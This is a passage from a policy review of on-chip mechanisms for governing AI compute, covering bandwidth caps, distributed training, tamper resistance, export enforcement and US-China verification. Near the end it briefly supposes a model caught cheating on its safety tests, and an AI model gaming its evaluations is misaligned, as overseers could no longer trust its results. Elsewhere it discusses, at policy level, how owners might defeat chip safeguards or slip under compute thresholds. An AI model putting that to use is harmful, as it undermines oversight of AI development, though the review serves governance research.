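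Neither version has an obvious location in the data center. Cluster management software can monitor all the connections, but the owner runs it. Chips, network cards and switches are easier to secure, but each can detect only the devices directly connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and issuing decryption keys only for permitted connections. Blackwell chips already have some of the necessary hardware, since they can encrypt NVLink connections.

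Bandwidth bottlenecking is still only a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues list basic open questions, including the right pod size and whether anyone can safely adjust a chip's limits after it leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They describe groups of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth for a chatbot's text but not for gradients, and think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. But they assume that inspectors can physically access the chips and keep monitoring them, which would be hard with smuggled chips.

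### Training over slow links

A cap of 256 chips per pod works only if nobody can train a dangerous model across many separate pods. About 125 such pods would contain the same 32,000 chips. If they could be used together efficiently over slow connections, the training time would fall from 31 years back toward 90 days.

In ordinary training, chips exchange gradients after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, has each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews the methods that followed. A 2025 version lets sites keep training while they exchange updates, and a 2026 version tolerates failures and can use different types of chip together.

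The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters in 2026. At two bytes per parameter, a full update is about 145 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The developers compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, which cuts the time to a few minutes at most. The chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing instead of waiting for data. The model matched Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, with substantially less training data.

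Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 0.5% of 10^26. For larger runs, Rahman relies on a simulation, in which a run of 10^25 operations over links of 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as the same run in one cluster. At 10^26 operations the losses are much worse, and the model would be only as good as one trained conventionally with about 2 × 10^25. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number. The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact figures at the top of the range are not very reliable.

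Rahman concludes that caps on internet bandwidth would probably fail. A developer can escape such caps by buying a better connection, but a limit inside the chip would apply whatever connection the owner bought. Rahman's figures suggest that a tight limit could make training much more expensive. For the run of 10^25 operations, the hardware cost rises from $31 million at 100 megabits per second to $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Those figures are for sites with the power of about 16 H100s each. Larger sites lose less efficiency, so the limit would probably have to be even tighter for pods of 256.

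A bandwidth limit of 10 megabits per second would also affect lawful customers. A pod that produced 100,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, would need only about 3 megabits per second. But loading a new model the size of Covenant-72B would take 32 hours, and a company that generates video could hardly use the pod at all.

O'Gara and colleagues also point out that pods exchange averaged gradients, so an owner who broke the limits on a few chips could use them to relay gradients for all the others. To escape licensing, the owner would have to defeat it on every chip.

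### Cheaper training and more use

Rahman uses a 2024 estimate that developers need three times less computation each year to train an equally good model. If that continues, a fixed cap loses its effect even if no pod ever communicates with another:

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Time on 256 chips | Cap that would keep it at 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 31 years | 256 chips |
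| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 years | 85 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.4 years | 28 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 14 months | 9 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 months | 3 |

Under the CNAS designs, the exporter can update the limits, provided the updates reach the chips. The last column shows that updates could shrink the cap to about the size of one server after three years. Few customers would want to buy chips under those terms.

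A cap that stayed at 256 would still keep chip owners from training the newest models. O'Gara and colleagues note that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, so the newest models would move further out of reach even as old ones became easy to copy. This would help a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival's military, but it would do much less for one that fears a particular capability, such as help with making a pathogen, because that capability becomes easier to reach every year.

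Limits can also be useful when they only make training more expensive. If slow links triple the cost of a run, a smuggler has to buy far more chips, which means using more shell companies and running more risk of discovery. Rahman thinks developers currently find the extra expense unattractive but might pay it if regulation left them no easier option.

By design, a cap on cluster size still lets developers run finished models. Rahman cites a 2024 estimate that the computation used to run a model over its lifetime is usually within a factor of ten of that used to train it. Developers can also get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and they have done so much more since the first "reasoning" models appeared in late 2024. The 125 pods could all run copies of a powerful model, downloaded or stolen, without breaking any limit. Reinforcement learning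 is also easier to spread across separate sites than the initial training. Metering could at least count all this computation, but the thresholds in current law apply to training.

O'Gara and colleagues expect dispersed training to weaken cluster limits and claims about what chips are computing the most, and licenses and location checks less. Rahman likewise recommends tracking the chips themselves, since a dispersed run needs more of them, and writes that location checks on enough chips would "preclude distributed training". That claim is too strong for checks accurate to a few hundred kilometers, which could confirm that 125 pods were in Malaysia without revealing that they were all training the same model.

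## Protecting the hardware against tampering

Licenses, meters, cluster limits and location checks all depend on keys and circuits that the chip's owner must not be able to copy or change. But the owner has the chip, and can open, measure and cut into it for years with nobody watching.

### When the owner is the attacker

Users of today's trusted execution environments have to trust that nobody with physical access will attack the hardware, as *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out. Cloud customers can reasonably trust this because cloud companies guard their buildings and have reputations to lose. Under an export rule, however, the chip has to resist tampering by the owner of the building that houses it.

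Nvidia has excluded sophisticated physical attacks from the threat model for its confidential computing since the original H100 white paper, and it does not seem to have said that Vera Rubin protects against them. Rubin's encrypted connections make tapping the wires much less useful, but they don't protect a chip that somebody has opened.

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers there have shown that physical attacks can defeat widely used confidential-computing hardware. AMD's October 2025 security bulletin announced no plans for a fix, because its product is not meant to withstand such attacks, and Intel (2025) did not change its position either. Ansari quotes a RAND report that found the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

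### Adversaries who fear being caught, and those who don't

CNAS's January 2024 report distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. They differ in how much an adversary will spend and whether it minds being caught. An adversary here is anyone who tries to defeat the mechanism, including an ordinary company.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner won't spend much on cheating. The owner might be a cloud company in an allied country that finds a reporting rule inconvenient. If caught, it could be fined and lose its supply of new chips, which is probably worth more than anything it could gain by cheating. Ansari expects commercial actors like this to attack the system's logic rather than the silicon, for instance by altering firmware or exploiting a flaw in the license check. Signed firmware and a properly enforced startup check can stop most of these attacks.

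In a covertly adversarial setting, the adversary will pay for a serious attack but wants to keep it secret. A government that has signed a treaty limiting AI training might be in this position. Being caught could cost it the treaty, its access to chips and the trust of its allies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes a condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

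*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* is the cost of being caught, and *G* is the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $100 million and being caught would cost $1 billion, the expected cost exceeds the gain whenever the chance of being caught is above 10 percent.

Tamper-evident hardware can provide that chance, as long as somebody looks at it. O'Gara and colleagues would require the signs of tampering to be quick and cheap to notice. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 100 of them. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random will find at least one with a probability of about

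1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent.

If the owner has tampered with only one chip, the same inspection has a 3 percent chance of finding it. In the example above, the expected cost of cheating would then be $30 million, less than the gain. Inspecting a sample of chips is therefore a good deterrent to large-scale tampering but does little to deter an owner who needs to open only one chip.

In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out. An obvious example is a group in China that holds smuggled chips and has help from state laboratories. The risk of being caught tampering won't deter this group, because no inspector will visit and it has already broken the rules. Only tamper-proof hardware helps here. O'Gara and colleagues define this as hardware that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with, so whether a chip counts as tamper-proof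 depends on who has it.

Ansari also uses three groups, but sorts adversaries by ability into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. The CNAS division seems more useful for choosing protection, because the same state laboratory is a covert adversary when it works on chips declared under a treaty and an open one when it works on smuggled chips. A chip can also move between settings. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case were in a covert setting while their owners still needed to satisfy Nvidia's inspectors, and in an open one once they reached China, where a tamper-evident seal would have made no difference.

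### Firmware first, then seals, then tamper-proofing

CNAS's January 2024 report proposes introducing protection in stages:

1. Chipmakers send exported chips a firmware update with an early version of the operating license, linked to the terms of the export license.
2. They make new chips tamper-evident, for places where inspectors can visit occasionally.
3. They harden later generations until the chips are tamper-proof and need fewer inspections.

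The report recommends the firmware stage for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. This is slightly odd, since the weakest protection would go where people have the most reason to attack it. But those chips would otherwise ship with no license check, and the report presents the firmware update only as an extra precaution.

The Commerce Department would then decide where a chip could be exported based partly on its security features. A tamper-evident chip might qualify for a country that admits inspectors but not for one that doesn't. The proposed Chip Security Act includes a weaker version of the later stages. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have the Commerce and Defense Departments assess anti-tamper features, which the government could make mandatory within two years.

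Tamper-evidence moves much of the work from engineers to inspectors, and BIS has very few inspectors in Asia. CSET's cost comparison favored pings over inspection visits, but a ping can't detect a broken seal.

Some researchers would rely much more on guards and inspectors than on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites. Seals and signing keys would only add to these protections, and inspectors would check that devices were correctly wired without having to examine the silicon. The system could work with existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests watching the hardware with tamper-evident security cameras. Both ideas suit governments that have agreed to open known data centers to each other,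 but they don't address chips kept in undeclared warehouses.

### How hardware can detect an intruder

Banks have used tamper-protected computers for decades to guard customers' PINs and other secrets. "Tamper Resistance," a chapter in Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the IBM 4758, the first commercial product to reach the top level of the US government's tamper-resistance standard. Its layers are the circuitry, aluminum shielding against electromagnetic leaks, a mesh that senses tampering, and potting (a solid filling that is hard to remove cleanly). Anderson and several students attacked it from 2000 to 2005. IBM's later 4765 was similar but fixed some of the bugs they had found. This suggests that a sealed box can hold up fairly well against skilled academics, but it is weaker evidence that one could withstand a state laboratory.

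The current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical protection:

- Level 1 asks for ordinary production-quality parts and no special defenses.
- Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as a seal or coating that shows damage when somebody opens the case.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure and circuits that erase the keys when somebody opens a cover.
- Level 4 requires protection that detects an intrusion from any direction, and defenses against abnormal voltage and temperature.

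CNAS's tamper-evident stage corresponds roughly to Level 2 and its tamper-proof stage to Level 4 or beyond. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a standard for AI hardware similar to Levels 3 and 4, with added requirements for high-performance chips and side-channel leaks. A side channel is something an attacker can measure from outside, such as how much power a chip draws or how long it takes to sign a number. If either varies with the private key, enough measurements may reveal the key without anyone opening the chip. Designers can make each calculation take the same time whatever the key is, or mix random numbers into it so power readings reveal less.

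These defenses take up space. Ansari doubts that they would fit comfortably in the 40,000-transistor blocks that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes, and thinks it is easier to put them together in one enclosure.

An enclosure must detect intrusion and respond to it. Besides a mesh, O'Gara and colleagues describe sensors that measure the enclosure's electrical properties and a radio that detects changes in how radio waves reflect inside it. The usual response is zeroization, or erasing the keys, possibly including one that the GPU needs to start. More drastic designs would blow fuses or destroy the silicon, for example by igniting a thin layer of material.

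Most tamper sensors need power, and an exported chip spends weeks unpowered in a crate. One solution is to power the sensors with a battery. Another is to derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip's enclosure. Damaging the enclosure alters these variations, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key, even if the damage happened while the power was off.

Tamper protection is harder for AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that both cooling and fast connections to other chips have to cross the boundary of a sealed enclosure, and each crossing is a possible way in. Sealing the enclosure also prevents owners from repairing the hardware inside. False alarms would be expensive if the response to tampering destroys the chip. At one false alarm per thousand chips per year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $5 million at the Malaysian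 order's price of $50,000 each.

The most ambitious enclosure is meant for the guarantee processor described earlier. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want it to resist tampering even by states, by wiping its secrets and permanently disabling the AI chip if anyone interferes. They are confident that some version is feasible but uncertain how secure it can be. Their plans include a prototype costing under $5,000 per unit, but they don't expect it to meet their full security requirements.

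### One stolen key

A smuggler who disables the license check on one H100 gains one working H100. A private key is more valuable, because a copy can sign false locations, false meter readings, and false reports about what a trusted execution environment has been running.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how the verifier uses the keys. If it checks only that a signature came from a genuine chip, one stolen key could sign for all 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case. If it knows which key belongs to which chip, the smuggler has to extract 2,400 keys. H100s already have unique keys, which make this matching possible. Some designs would make location pings anonymous to protect owners' privacy, and they would need another way to detect one key being used for many chips.

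Once somebody discovers that a key has been stolen, the verifier can revoke its certificate so that nobody will accept its signatures. A registry of chips, owners and sites would help detect theft, because a copied key may be used in two places at once or to sign for more computation than one chip could do. An inspector could also disconnect a server from the network, have each GPU sign a random number, and compare the replies with the registry. If a chip is missing from its rack but its key is still being used to answer daily pings, somebody has probably copied the key.

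Revoking a chip's certificate makes a key stolen from that chip useless, but the chip itself can keep training models unless it also needs a license to run.

### The cost of breaking thousands of chips

A state could probably defeat the protections on any single chip it holds, given enough time, and this is a common objection to the whole approach. Ansari accepts that states with specialized laboratories can cut and rewire circuits or read signals from inside an opened chip. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, and a method that works once in a laboratory may be far too slow to use on all of them.

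The total cost of an attack is roughly

*F* + *c* × *N*,

where *F* is the cost of working out the method, *c* is the cost of applying it to one chip, and *N* is the number of chips. Suppose *F* is $100 million. Spread over the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case, that adds about $42,000 to the cost of each, nearly doubling the price. Spread over 140,000 chips, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, it adds only about $700. The cost of research therefore won't deter a large smuggling program, and designers have to make *c* high.

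If opening and altering one chip took a skilled team and its equipment a week, 2,400 chips would take 46 team-years and 140,000 would take about 2,700. A determined government could assemble 46 teams to finish in a year, but 2,700 is hard to imagine. If a technician could alter a chip in an hour, about 70 technicians could alter all 140,000 in a year, and the protection would be nearly worthless. Petrie's target is for embedded off-switches to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is at most $100,000 per chip, or twice the price in the Malaysian order. A defense that strong would make smuggling not worthwhile for almost anyone.

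Ansari thinks even a very capable state could not plausibly afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, and argues that for companies and non-state groups, protection only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari would accept protection that only ensures attacks leave evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it monitors nuclear sites. That standard is sensible for a treaty, but it would not prevent tampering with smuggled chips in China unless altering each chip costs enough.

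States can also avoid the cost of tampering with each chip separately, for example by exploiting a flaw in shared firmware. Ansari worries more about a supply-chain attack, in which someone inserts a back door during design, manufacture or packaging and it spreads to a whole production run. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for attackers to find the security circuits, but also harder for defenders to find a hidden change. Petrie and colleagues propose random inspections of the supply chain, which would at least make such an attack riskier.

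The cost of attacking each chip will change over time, because the microscopes and ion beams used are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues hope that the chips' working life of around three years will help, because each new generation could fix the last one's flaws and make attackers start again. That may be optimistic, given that the H100 reached the market in late 2022 and Nvidia still supports Hopper chips in Fleet Intelligence. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design from chip to chip, so that one successful method works on only a fraction of them.

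### Paying people to attack the chips

All these arguments depend on figures that can only come from real attacks. In its January 2024 report, CNAS recommends that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, set up red-teaming programs, in which experts try to break a product on behalf of its maker or a regulator, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security of AI chips already on sale.

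A well-designed prize could measure *c* directly by paying teams to break one chip and then timing them on the next ten. It would have to cover physical attacks, which the chipmakers' own rules exclude, and include a commitment to fix what the teams found. The Georgia Tech researchers responsibly disclosed their results to AMD and Intel, and neither company changed its position on physical attacks.

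CNAS's December 2024 paper recommends that government-funded research draw on the US intelligence community's expertise in defending hardware against sophisticated attacks. Intelligence agencies probably know best how a government laboratory could attack a chip, but foreign buyers may distrust a chip that those agencies helped design.

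## Export enforcement and AI safety as reasons for the same hardware

How well a chip has to resist tampering depends on what the protection is for. The CNAS designs are meant to enforce export rules and to let governments check that developers are building AI safely, in the United States as well as abroad. Both purposes lead to roughly the same hardware, but the arguments for them have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

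### The argument from smuggling

The export argument in CNAS's December 2024 paper runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could help hostile states and other irresponsible actors with cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance, so the US has reason to keep the best chips from them.
2. The present rules are easy to evade.
3. They are also blunt and have to keep expanding, at a growing cost to American firms.
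4. Hardware could show where a chip is, or limit what its owner can do with it.
5. The government could then enforce its rules better and make them narrower.

The last step is the weakest, because better hardware would let a government narrow its rules but wouldn't make it do so. The hardware could also help a government expand them. One benefit of location checks listed in the paper's own table is that they would show which countries resell chips to China, allowing "surgical expansions to export controls and sanctions".

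### The argument from unpredictable models

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri then point out that a problem would remain even if export controls worked:

1. The most advanced models gain new capabilities in ways that are hard to predict, which makes it hard to ensure that they are safe.
2. They spread quickly, including to people who would misuse them.
3. To reduce these risks, governments might have to monitor AI so closely that they invaded people's privacy and got in the way of harmless users.
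4. Hardware could instead prove a few facts, such as how much computation a developer used, without revealing code or data.
5. Governments could use such proofs to verify limits on training, at home or under a treaty.

The AI safety argument concerns lawful owners of chips, including American companies, so it doesn't depend on smuggling and requires the hardware even on chips that never leave the United States. As an example, Fist told Wired in January 2024 that a protocol could let a company deploy a model only after the model had scored above a set threshold on a safety evaluation (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

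On-chip mechanisms had a specific safety use under US law when CNAS published its designs. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs and cloud providers to report such runs by foreign customers. It also required reports of clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. CNAS's January 2024 report says that on-chip mechanisms could make developers' reports credible, and the December 2024 paper lists the order among current regulations that the hardware could help enforce. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

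Ansari thinks the order still set a useful precedent because it showed that governments can run a reporting system based on computation, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to cheat. California and the EU still have computation thresholds. But the revocation removed the federal rule that CNAS had named, so the safety argument now depends more on treaties, which are a much harder case.

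### Which mechanism serves which purpose

Three of the mechanisms serve both purposes, while metering and trusted execution environments matter mainly for safety:

| Mechanism | In export enforcement | In safety rules or a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows that a chip is not in a forbidden country | Helps confirm that declared chips have not moved |
| Operating license | Stops smuggled chips | Stops chips whose owner breaks an agreement |
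| Cluster limit | Lets less trusted buyers have chips for other work | Caps the size of training runs |
| Metering and data checks | Little direct use | Show how large a training run was and what data went in |
| Trusted execution environment | Supports attestation | Lets one country test another's model without seeing its code |

The two purposes also call for different ways of using the hardware. Aarne and Petrie discuss these in an April 2025 report for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The report covers flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, the design in which a guarantee processor accompanies each AI chip. In a verification system, owners can use their chips as they like, but others can ask them for proof of what they did. A government that gets no proof must respond in other ways, such as stopping further sales. In a ruleset system, the processor blocks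 anything that breaks the rules, and the same rules apply to every owner. In a discretionary system, an authority can restrict particular chips more or less as it chooses, for example by refusing to renew a license.

Stopping smuggled chips requires discretion, since a smuggler will ignore a request for proof. Two rival states would more easily agree to verification, or to rules that bound them both equally, than to that discretion.

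### How much error each purpose can bear

Export enforcement is useful even when it is unreliable. A location check that found half of the diverted chips would make smuggling much riskier, and a false alarm would require only one BIS visit to a data center.

A treaty leaves much less room for error than export enforcement does. Suppose the US and China each have 2 million AI chips and agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or 1.6 percent of either country's chips. A verifier who accounted for 98 percent of a country's chips would miss 40,000, which is enough for a violation. A false alarm would also be more serious, because one government would be accusing the other of cheating.

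According to Aarne and Petrie, getting around limits on training would require tampering with many devices, but a few might be enough to deploy or fine-tune a model in a forbidden way. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model.) Getting a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one device. Making it too expensive to break thousands of chips would therefore stop most smugglers but would not be enough to enforce some treaties.

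The two purposes also differ in who has to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that a government can enforce its own export controls with a mechanism that other countries don't trust. A treaty between the US and China would need a chip that both trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could review an existing open-source design together or develop a new one. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own version of the guarantee processor. Every device would contain both versions and lock down if their outputs didn't match, so a back door in one would be useless without the same back door in the other. The duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the device's price to 10 percent, though Aarne and Petrie offer these figures only as an illustration.

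Both sides would also have to watch the factories, for instance with cameras and staff from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie would have testers examine about one finished device in every thousand in great detail. If somebody had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sample would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 percent.

With 100 altered devices, the figure falls below 10 percent. The other safeguards, such as distributing devices to customers at random, would have to catch cases involving only a few altered devices.

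### Where one purpose helps the other

CNAS's January 2024 report says that once the security features are on the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately". This may be the best reason for combining the export enforcement and AI safety arguments. New chips take years to replace old ones, so if governments waited for a treaty before adding the hardware, they would wait years more before they could rely on it. Export enforcement is a reason to pay for the hardware before there is a treaty.

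Export enforcement and AI safety also share research. AI companies want better physical security and confidential computing to protect their models from theft. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri argue that the same work would help hardware-enabled mechanisms, since much of the threat is the same. The threats overlap less when the attacker owns the chip and can work on it for years than when a thief breaks into a data center.

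Scher and Thiergart say export controls also keep AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement for it to work. They also say a treaty might not be necessary, at least in the short term, if the US kept its lead with strong export controls and guarded its models very closely. It could then control the most advanced AI by regulating its own companies. On this view, enforcing export controls is itself a safety policy, but only while China stays well behind. Ansari cites an assessment that Chinese models have become competitive within months of the leading American releases.

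A feature built for export enforcement may also be unsuitable for a treaty. Aarne and Petrie warn that designs meant for commercial use would often lack the security or the functions needed for high-stakes verification between states. A chip with a license check that only the US can renew would put hardware in place before a treaty, but China would have no reason to accept it.

### An agreement with the country that is being denied chips

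A treaty with China would have to cover Chinese-made chips. The US can require a security module in every Nvidia chip but not in chips that Chinese companies design and make at home, and China is investing heavily in such chips to reduce its dependence on foreign ones. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. If that is happening, export controls are reducing the share of China's computing power that any American mechanism could reach.

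The two policies also have different aims. The export rules exist partly to keep the US ahead, while a limit on training would also apply to American companies and could reduce their lead. A government that cares most about keeping that lead will want hardware that restrains only rival countries.

Control over licenses raises the same problem. Ansari rates remote disablement a strong fit for agreements between two countries because the seller keeps leverage after the sale. But Ansari adds that its political feasibility depends on whether the two countries can share the authority to switch chips off. In the CNAS designs, an American company or agency could hold that authority alone.

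Aarne and Petrie describe a way to combine the two aims, loosely modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would accept common safety rules and jointly restrict what non-members could get. If China joined, it would presumably expect chips in return. The January 2024 CNAS report suggests a small step in this direction, in which the Commerce Department might relax its presumption of refusing licenses for lower-risk customers in China if chipmakers built in the right features. Buyers would then accept the hardware as a condition for getting chips. That seems a much better basis for a treaty than using the hardware to withhold them, but it would mean selling China chips that many supporters of export controls want to keep from it.

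### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Computation is a more useful measure for export enforcement than for AI safety, because a government worried about a particular capability needs to know what a model can do, and the number of operations indicates this only roughly.

Developers can also get around a threshold based on the number of operations. In one method Ansari describes, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A reliable meter would detect the teacher's training. Fine-tuning is harder to deal with because it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is at most about 320 H100s for 90 days, which would fall below most proposed limits.

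Aarne and Petrie reply that the advances that make old capabilities cheap also improve the largest models. They conclude that whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use better models to defend against weaker ones, so an agreement would only have to govern the most advanced models of the day. Their argument is plausible for computer security, where a defender with a better model can find and fix a flaw first, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, since a better model doesn't make people immune to a pathogen that a weaker one helped to design.

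They also concede that no chip could simply detect malicious use. Someone looking for flaws in a computer system runs much the same program whether they plan to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Fist defended on-chip controls to Wired by comparing them with the network of seismometers that detects underground nuclear tests and supports treaties banning tests above a certain size. "Verification technologies were absolutely key to guaranteeing treaties", Fist said.

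The US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check the size of explosions. A seismometer can indicate how large an explosion was without revealing the bomb's design, much as a signed meter reading would give the size of a training run without revealing the model.

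Fist's comparison to seismic monitoring of nuclear tests fails because the monitored country would control the instrument. The shock from an underground test reaches seismometers in other countries, where the country that set off the bomb can't tamper with them, whereas the meter for a training run would be inside a chip in the monitored country's own data center. Satellites might detect the heat of a large data center, but as Ansari notes, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Location checks come closest to seismic monitoring because they rely on the speed of light, which nobody can change, but they still work only if the chip's owner hasn't stolen the key.

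A seismometer also can't prevent a nuclear test, whereas an operating license can stop a chip from running, so a country that would accept seismic monitoring by its neighbors might well refuse to let them switch off its computers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer parallel. Its inspectors account for nuclear material and visit the sites where it is held, with the consent of the countries involved. Ansari, who uses the IAEA as a template, lists several limits to the comparison. Border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, which chips don't give off. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. And someone who steals an AI model can copy it, which isn't possible with uranium.

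In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers hoped that on-chip mechanisms would let policymakers think beyond "slow and complex structures" such as the IAEA. Fifteen months later, Aarne and Petrie proposed an international body much like the IAEA, which would keep registries of chips, factories and data centers and carry out random inspections. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating. They argued that inspections would be needed because no enclosure would at first be tamper-proof against an owner with unlimited access.

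### The least mature mechanisms

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how ready they were for use, and rated how well each would suit domestic rules, an agreement between two countries, a treaty among many, and self-regulation by companies. Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. On-chip metering, proof of what a developer trained, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches still need research and development. Domestic rules can rely largely on existing tools, such as cloud companies' billing records.

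Physical inspections, chip registries and power monitoring are exceptions in Ansari's own ratings. They also suit a treaty well, and each is either usable now, at least in a basic form, or close to it. The mechanisms a treaty still lacks are mostly those inside the chip.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in November 2024. They thought the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research, but that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they were needed very soon, because access to data centers could often substitute for technology. They also recommended interviews and whistleblower programs. These measures require a great deal of political will. Inspectors can visit a signatory's declared data centers, but nobody will give them access to smuggled chips. Hardware is therefore harder to replace in export enforcement, even though it would have to do more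 under a treaty.

Ansari also warns that time is short, because the US and its allies can require new features only while they dominate the manufacture of advanced chips. Using the January 2024 CNAS estimates, development and deployment would take between five and a half and eight years. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the allies' dominance fades by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036. These dates are very rough, and the ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature rather than a survey of engineers. Either way, Ansari advises governments to fund the research before they pass laws that depend on it.

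### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council, which use nearly identical wording, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions verification, and neither does *Urgent* (2026), a short report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

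Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On-chip metering wouldn't help, because a count of operations can't show whether a person approved a strike. Also in November, BIS tightened its chip rules against China.

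Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the US and China cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

The new incident channel might be a place to start. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a developer catches a model making a sophisticated attempt to cheat on its safety tests. The developer's government might want to warn other countries, but they could suspect that the warning was a trick to slow them down. If the data center routinely kept records that outsiders could verify, the government could show that the incident had happened. This would require guarantee processors in a few data centers rather than on every AI chip in both countries.

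## Privacy, back doors and foreign buyers' trust

A buyer might object to a chip with these mechanisms because it reveals private information, because attackers could exploit it, or because it gives a government power over a machine that the government doesn't own. Critics often call all of these "back doors", but a chip can have one problem without the others. For example, a location check reveals roughly where a chip is but can't stop it, while an operating license can stop the chip without revealing much to the licensing authority.

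### What each mechanism discloses

In the CNAS designs, each mechanism on its own discloses a narrow set of facts:

| Mechanism | What it discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's identity and its greatest possible distance from a server | Whoever runs the servers, such as BIS or the chipmaker |
| Attestation | The chip's identity, firmware and settings | Whoever asks |
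| Operating license | The chip's identity and when it needs a new license | The licensing authority |
| Metering | Counts of operations, running time, power and data transfer | The regulator or cloud company that gets the readings |
| Cluster limit | The identities or number of connected chips | The other chips |
| Trusted execution environment | The result of a computation that both sides agreed to | The verifier |

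Aarne, Fist and Withers write in CNAS's January 2024 report that on-chip governance "does not require secret monitoring of users". The owner would instead make claims that others could check through a trusted execution environment. This is true of the designs, since a ping and a signed meter reading both work when the owner knows about them.

The design doesn't require secret monitoring, but it doesn't prevent it either. Nvidia keeps most of its system closed, so a customer can't confirm that a chip sends only what it should. Monitoring that owners know about would also be hard to refuse. Aarne, Fist and Withers would use operating licenses against anyone who "refuses to participate in a legally required verification process", so an owner would have to hand over the information or lose the use of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy protection for chip owners among the problems that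 still need work.

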